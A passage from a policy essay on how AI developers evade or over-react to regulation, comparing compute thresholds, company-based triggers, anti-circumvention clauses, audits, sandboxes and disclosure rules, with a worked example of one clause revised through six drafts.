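| Withholding | Early guidance, safe harbours, sandboxes, phased deadlines | GDPR, Article 36; AI Act, Article 57 |
| Restricting too much | Duties of reasonable care, protection for narrow safeguards | The AI Act's ban on tools for intimate images |
| Disclosing little | Templates, audits, protected reporting | AI Act, Article 53; Illinois SB 315; California SB 53 |

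AI laws are so recent that much of the evidence for these tools comes from tax, competition and pollution law.

### Thresholds that are harder to dodge

If a law counts every use of compute, developers can't avoid it by shifting compute into uses it leaves out. The AI Act comes close to doing so, and California's SB 53 counts everything except, perhaps, synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that even a full count leaves open. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training? If a regulated model discovers a better design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model with little compute, do the old model's duties also apply to the new one? Two states with identically worded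 laws could answer differently, so duties might apply to a model in one state but not in the other.

Cumulative counting does not address developers that use less compute to stay under the threshold. Graduated duties do, because costs rise gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. Until December 2014, British home buyers who paid £250,000 owed 1% in stamp duty, or £2,500. A buyer who paid £1 more owed 3% of the whole price, about £7,500. Michael Best and Henrik Kleven, in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* (2018), found that sales were clustered just below such thresholds and scarce just above them. The government then applied each rate only to the part of the price above its threshold, which removed the jump in tax at £250,000. An AI law could similarly require more days of outside testing as training compute rises.

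The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended some of the lighter treatment for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat bigger firms. According to the recitals, companies that outgrow that category need a smooth transition. The extension moves the jump in obligations from about 250 employees to about 750 but does not remove it.

If a threshold creates only a presumption, the regulator can correct it in individual cases. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as test results, the number of parameters and the number of business users. A developer therefore can't be sure of escaping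 the rules by trimming a training run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a similar mechanism. In 2024 the Commission used it to designate Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few users to meet the law's thresholds. It also accepted arguments that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should not be designated even though they had enough users. The iPad decision took almost eight months, and an AI model can be out of date in that time.

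Regular updating keeps a threshold from becoming outdated. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. In the United States, Congress would have to write such a power carefully, because an agency that changed a threshold under a vague statute could lose in court. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the end of Chevron deference, under which courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for very important decisions.

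Updating a compute threshold does not help if compute stops predicting capability. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could once roughly forecast a model's capability from the resources a company put into pre-training, and that rules built on this are in trouble if pre-training runs are no longer growing. After Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, the LessWrong user backslashN worried that plans to monitor only the largest computing clusters faced the same problem.

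Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They give several reasons:

- Companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods, and legislators without technical training can follow them.
- OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little compute to count under the thresholds then proposed. A company trigger would cover it.
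- Some risks come from the company, such as a failure to vet staff or to guard a valuable algorithm.
- Nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The company reports at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or selling.

A company could try to spread its spending over several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, employment and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The three state laws count affiliates' revenue to prevent the same kind of evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend well below $1 billion, and they admit that they have no very good answer. Their proposal has not been tried in the form they suggest. The state laws combine a company test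 with a compute threshold, and they are too new to show how well a company test works.

### Anti-circumvention clauses and outside assessment

An anti-circumvention clause applies a rule to arrangements made to escape it. Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* reproduces Article 13 of the DMA, which forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to stay below the law's thresholds. If the Commission suspects this, it may demand information, and it may designate the company as a gatekeeper anyway. Article 13(4) covers any conduct that undermines compliance, including screen design. Glade Michel Wirtz's *Scare screens and dark patterns*, a law firm's note, connects it with warnings that frighten users away from a choice the law gives them.

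Lawmakers were right to expect companies to argue that one service should count as several. When the Commission was deciding which services to designate, Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers and the App Store five separate stores, depending on the device. The Commission treated each as a single service. Because Apple had not reorganised anything, the dispute tested the law's definitions more than Article 13. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, compare enforcing the anti-circumvention rules to the fairground game in which hitting one mole brings up another.

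The AI Act has no equally general clause. Recital 22 mentions preventing circumvention, but a recital only helps courts to interpret the binding articles. A binding provision imposes fines for deliberately misclassifying a high-risk system, but it covers only that scheme. Yew and colleagues recommend stating explicitly that the Act still covers a system after a company adds a human or a layer of ordinary software. They also mention a proposal to turn the law into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" that covers ordinary programs too. Companies could then no longer escape the law by arguing that their product was not AI, but the law would also cover a great deal of harmless software.

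Clarifying a definition can also give companies a new way to avoid the rules. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product can count as high-risk, and companies complained that they could not tell what a safety function was. The 2026 amendments define it by the purpose that the provider gives the system, and exclude purposes such as convenience and performance optimisation. Suppose a company sells software that slows a factory machine when it starts to overheat. It could describe the software as a way to save energy, even if workers rely on it to prevent fires. An authority might reject that description, but the amended definition gives the company a new argument that the software is not high-risk.

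Outside assessors can check how companies describe their own systems. Yew and colleagues want independent bodies to carry out risk assessments under the AI Act, although the Act's recitals favour limiting their role while certifiers lack experience. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that a second review helps, since state auditors found far more possible problems than the city had.

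Who chooses and pays the auditor matters too. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment is strong evidence about audits of quantities that instruments can measure. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is harder, but auditors have the same incentive to please a paying client. Illinois can consider that incentive before its audits of frontier developers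 begin in 2028.

### Guidance, safe harbours and deadlines

A company that withholds a product because it cannot tell what a rule means may launch it once someone explains the rule. In the earlier example, more certainty was worth over twice the cost of complying. The GDPR requires regulators to reply by a set deadline when a company consults them on high-risk processing. The DMA lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission whether its planned measures would comply, but the Commission can decline to answer.

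The best evidence that guidance helps is GovAI's finding that delays became rarer as regulators clarified data protection law, though companies' growing experience may also explain the decline. Guidance takes staff, and the EU's unit for evaluating models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The same officials may have to answer developers' questions and carry out the inspections described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Regulators should also publish their answers, with companies' secrets removed, or the companies with the most lawyers will understand the law better than everyone else.

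A safe harbour is a promise not to punish a company that meets certain conditions. A sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, and Article 57 of the AI Act combines the two. A company that keeps to an agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine under the Act, although it must still compensate anyone it harms. Data protection authorities must take part if the system uses personal data, which matters because data protection law caused most of the delays in Europe. EU member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

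Evidence on sandboxes comes mostly from finance. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that fintech firms admitted to the UK's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that were not. Investors evidently value a regulator's attention, but the result does not show that a sandbox would lead a large AI developer with plenty of money to launch a product sooner.

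Researchers could study the effect of safe harbours by comparing the number of mental health apps available in Utah and Illinois. Utah gives makers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they write, file and follow a safety policy. Illinois banned AI therapy, after which the app Ash became unavailable there.

Phased deadlines help companies prepare only if the guidance arrives before the deadline. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The EU then postponed the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that this only gave more time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay also hurt companies that had prepared on schedule, and they may wait next time.

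The Commission originally proposed that the duties start a set period after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. A floating date would have spared companies from having to comply before the standards were ready. It would also have given industry a reason to delay the standards, because its experts sit on the committees that write them.

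### Reasonable care

Companies over-restrict when they pay for every failure. Under a duty of reasonable care, a company pays only if its precautions were inadequate. In the earlier age-check example, a chatbot company expected to lose €500 for each minor it admitted, so it turned away everyone who looked under 25. If a care standard cut the expected loss to €300 per minor, refusing people who look under 21 would cost the company €25,500, against €28,500 for the stricter cut-off. It would choose 21, which would admit 1,350 more adults and 35 more minors. If the standard were so lenient that the expected loss fell below about €82, the cheapest cut-off would be 18, and 150 minors would get in.

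The AI Act's new ban on tools that create intimate images uses this approach for general image generators. Providers need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. The recital lists examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output, and of lawful uses, such as cartoons and apps for trying on clothes. A company can therefore keep its image editor and add a filter. The ban took effect only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies will do this. Germany's law on hateful posts, which fined platforms for systematic failures instead of single mistakes, is modest evidence that they might.

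A law can also protect people whom a company wrongly refuses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to handle complaints about it. A similar duty for chatbots would give adults mistaken for children a way to regain access, and would create a record of how often this happens.

### Making disclosure informative

Templates stop companies from choosing which questions to answer. OpenAI, for example, revealed more about its training data on the EU's form than in the free text that California accepts. But if a form's questions are vague, companies can give vague answers and still comply. The question about the amount of text in the training data could ask for a number instead of a broad range. A company that can show that publication would harm it could give the number to the regulator alone.

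Audits catch false or empty statements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish how they divide their compute between serving customers, improving models and other work, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would describe about 30 projects, drawn at random from those the company says do not make its models more capable, and an outside auditor would check the whole report. A company that labeled its main research "safety" would risk having one of the mislabeled projects drawn. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports into the frameworks that SB 53 already makes enforceable, and later into something like financial filings, where false statements bring heavier penalties. They expect chief executives to check figures more carefully when liable for them.

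Protected reporting deals with companies that avoid learning bad news. In the earlier example, a safety test was not worth running if publishing a fault would cost the company $8 million. If the company could report the fault to the regulator in confidence, at a cost of $2 million, the test would be worth

0.2 × (10 − 2) − 1 = $0.6 million,

and the company would run it. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not fine them for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. NASA has received well over a million reports, so people do report when it is safe, although that does not measure how many accidents the system has prevented. California keeps incident reports under SB 53 out of its public records law and will publish anonymous summaries. The public learns less about each incident, and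 has to trust the state to act on it.

### One clause in six drafts

An invented clause shows how each repair can invite a new response. A developer plans a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that would earn $60 million a year in the jurisdiction. Complying with the clause costs $20 million a year, the fine for a breach is $500 million, and a developer that tries to comply has a 1% chance of being fined. If it complies, it gains

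60 − 20 − 0.01 × 500 = $35 million.

*Draft 1: A developer that pre-trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must have outsiders test it for catastrophic capabilities before release.* The developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning, so the rule doesn't require outside testing. If the rearrangement costs $1 million, the developer gains $59 million.

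Draft 2 counts all compute, including compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The developer now has to cut the total by 17%. Under the earlier assumption that a cut of *s* per cent costs 0.02 × *s*² million dollars, this costs about $5.6 million. The developer gains about $54 million, so it makes the cut.

*Draft 3: Required testing rises with compute and costs $2 million for each 10^25 FLOP above 2 × 10^25.* The planned model still owes $20 million of testing. Each 1% cut in the run now saves $0.24 million, and the best cut is 6%, which leaves the developer only $0.7 million better off and still under nearly all the duties. However, a small company with a model of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which owed nothing before, must now spend $4 million on testing. If it earns $3 million in the jurisdiction, it blocks users there.

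*Draft 4: The duties fall on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, with affiliates included, and the regulator may designate any other developer whose models are as capable as theirs.* The small company comes back, and the large one has no reason to shrink its training run. But a mid-sized developer now has a reason to hide how capable its model is. Suppose publishing an excellent test score would raise its chance of designation from 10% to 40%, and designation would cost it $20 million. Publishing would raise its expected costs by $6 million. If the score would bring in only $4 million in new sales, the developer keeps the score private or never runs the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject triggers based on dangerous capabilities partly for this reason.

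*Draft 5: The regulator may disregard any arrangement with avoidance as one of its main purposes, and fine the company.* This catches the hidden test score, if the regulator can prove the purpose. It also worries the large developer, which makes many ordinary decisions that could look like avoidance, such as licensing a model from a partner or cancelling an expensive test. If its lawyers now put the chance of a fine at 9%, launching the model brings in

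60 − 20 − 0.09 × 500 = −$5 million,

and the developer withholds it, although it never planned to avoid anything.

*Draft 6: The regulator may fine only arrangements that no reasonable developer could defend, and must give a binding answer to any company that asks in advance.* If the chance of a fine falls to 2%, the developer gains $30 million and launches. But if a ruling takes six months, the developer loses half a year's gain, or $15 million, and users get the product late. Companies will also copy whatever arrangements the regulator has approved, including ones it approved reluctantly.

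The figures are invented, and different figures would change some of the steps. If the fine in Draft 5 were $50 million, the developer would launch even at a 9% risk. A lawmaker who believed that a clause had to be vague could therefore lower the penalty to make it less frightening, but companies that really were avoiding the law would also have less to fear.

### Certainty against reach

Open-ended anti-avoidance rules catch schemes that lawmakers did not foresee, but companies cannot tell in advance exactly what the rules forbid, so some withhold products. Lawmakers therefore have to balance preventing avoidance against making companies more cautious.

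People who prefer bright lines stress that everyone can apply them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, though it does not think compute should be the only test. The legal economist Louis Kaplow showed in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the number of people affected matters, because a precise rule takes more effort to write but the work is done once, while a vague standard makes every company buy legal advice. Larsen and colleagues add that a limit on a measured quantity such as perplexity, though open to gaming, is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Their point matters because a flexible duty catches more only if the regulator decides what it means, since a company that decides for itself can use the flexibility to its own advantage.

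People who prefer discretion reply that precise rules do not stay simple. The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that advisers exploit each gap in a precise rule and lawmakers patch it with more detail, so a broad anti-abuse standard can make the whole law shorter. The bonuses paid in wine that McBarnet describes illustrate this cycle. Glade Michel Wirtz calls the specific wording of the DMA's duties both a strength and a weakness, and says it makes them fairly simple to apply. The argument for discretion is stronger than usual for AI because training methods change faster than legislatures can amend a numerical threshold. But it depends on a regulator that understands those methods, and 36 people is a small team for that.

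Others would accept some avoidance in exchange for clear rules. Yew and colleagues allow that loopholes may be an inherent feature of written law, as Katz and Sandroni's proof also implies, and that some produce useful innovation. On this view, a lawmaker should ask how much harm a loophole does before closing it. That would excuse a developer that stays under a compute threshold by training a weaker and safer model, but not a company that moves a dangerous model into an exempt subsidiary. This position is sensible where each case does little harm, but it is hard to defend for catastrophic risks, where avoiding a single safeguard could lead to disaster.

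The UK's 2013 general rule against tax avoidance is a compromise between these views. Graham Aaronson, the lawyer whose 2011 report led to it, advised against a broad rule because it would make ordinary tax planning uncertain. The rule applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using it. A company doing ordinary tax planning can therefore be fairly confident that the rule does not apply to it.

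An AI law could borrow both the wording and the panel from tax law, at least for the largest developers. There are few enough of them that a regulator could answer their questions individually, and they can afford to ask. The thousands of companies that sell hiring or teaching software cannot each have a private ruling, so they have a greater need for fixed rules and published examples. The main doubt is whether a panel could work quickly enough, because a tax panel can take months to review a past transaction and an AI developer wants an answer before a launch.

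### Attacking a draft before it becomes law

Computer security teams pay people to break into their own systems, which they call red teaming. Yew and colleagues propose doing the same to laws, and cite an earlier attempt by the policy analyst Neil Chilson on California's vetoed SB 1047. A legislature could organise such a review in a few steps:

1. Invent three or four companies of different sizes, with products, budgets and plans.
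2. Give each to a team of lawyers and engineers, and ask for the cheapest lawful response to the draft.
3. Ask a separate team, including people the law is meant to protect, to look for products and users that companies would drop.
4. Estimate what each response would save the company, how much harm it would do and whether a regulator would notice.
5. Amend the draft, then repeat the exercise, since the amendments will have created new openings.

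The third step is easy to forget. Reviewers who look only for clever schemes will keep tightening the law, as in Draft 5, and overlook honest companies that leave.

Dean and Larsen published their proposal on compute reports together with a list of ways to defeat it. A company could run experiments on computers outside the count, or label research on better models as something else. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. No developer has tried the system, so the estimate is untested, but a legislator can see which checks it depends on. The vetoed SB 1047 had no such list, although its drafters revised its threshold for coverage several times. Pistillo and Villalobos show that the last version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as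 versions of them that developers fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. The cost thresholds would have spared smaller developers as compute got cheaper, but they would also have given developers two new limits to stay under.

Publishing a list of loopholes helps companies use them. This is a weak reason to keep the list secret before a law is adopted, because lawmakers can still close the gaps and large companies employ people to find them anyway. It is a better reason to keep quiet about a gap that the legislature has decided to leave open. AI may make it cheaper to review laws for loopholes. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme have proposed Shelter Check, a system that would let legislators and tax authorities search a new rule for loopholes before issuing it. The evidence for reviewing laws for loopholes is still a handful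 of examples, none of which shows that companies avoided a law less because of the review.

### Data to collect from the first day

Many questions about how developers respond to regulation remain open because nobody recorded the relevant facts at the time. GovAI had to infer companies' reasons for delaying releases, and nobody knows how many employers New York's hiring law covers. A regulator could ask for a short list of such facts.

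| Response | What to record |
|---|---|
| Withholding | Release dates in each jurisdiction, the company's reason at the time, and how long the regulator took to answer questions |
| Staying below a threshold | Planned and final compute for each large training run, divided by use |
| Changing category | Every company that decides a rule does not cover it, with its reason |
| Restricting too much | Users refused, complaints, and how many refusals turned out to be mistakes |
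| Disclosing little | The number of safety tests run, including those the company did not publish |

A company's reason for a delay is most useful if the company gives it in confidence when it makes the decision, before it has a public argument to defend. Compute figures could come from logs like those Dean and Larsen describe, which record the chips, hours and data that each job used. The list should also include some facts about AI itself, because a rule can fail when the technology changes even if nobody avoids it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would track how much of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, as would Kaplan.

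The cost of reporting can push a small company out of the market, so a regulator might ask the largest developers for full reports and take a random sample of the rest. The regulator also needs figures from before the duties begin, and ideally from a similar place without them, to tell responses to the law from existing trends. It is largely too late to collect these earlier figures for the EU's frontier models. But the duties on hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027, which leaves the authorities a year to record what companies sell, to whom and with which features.
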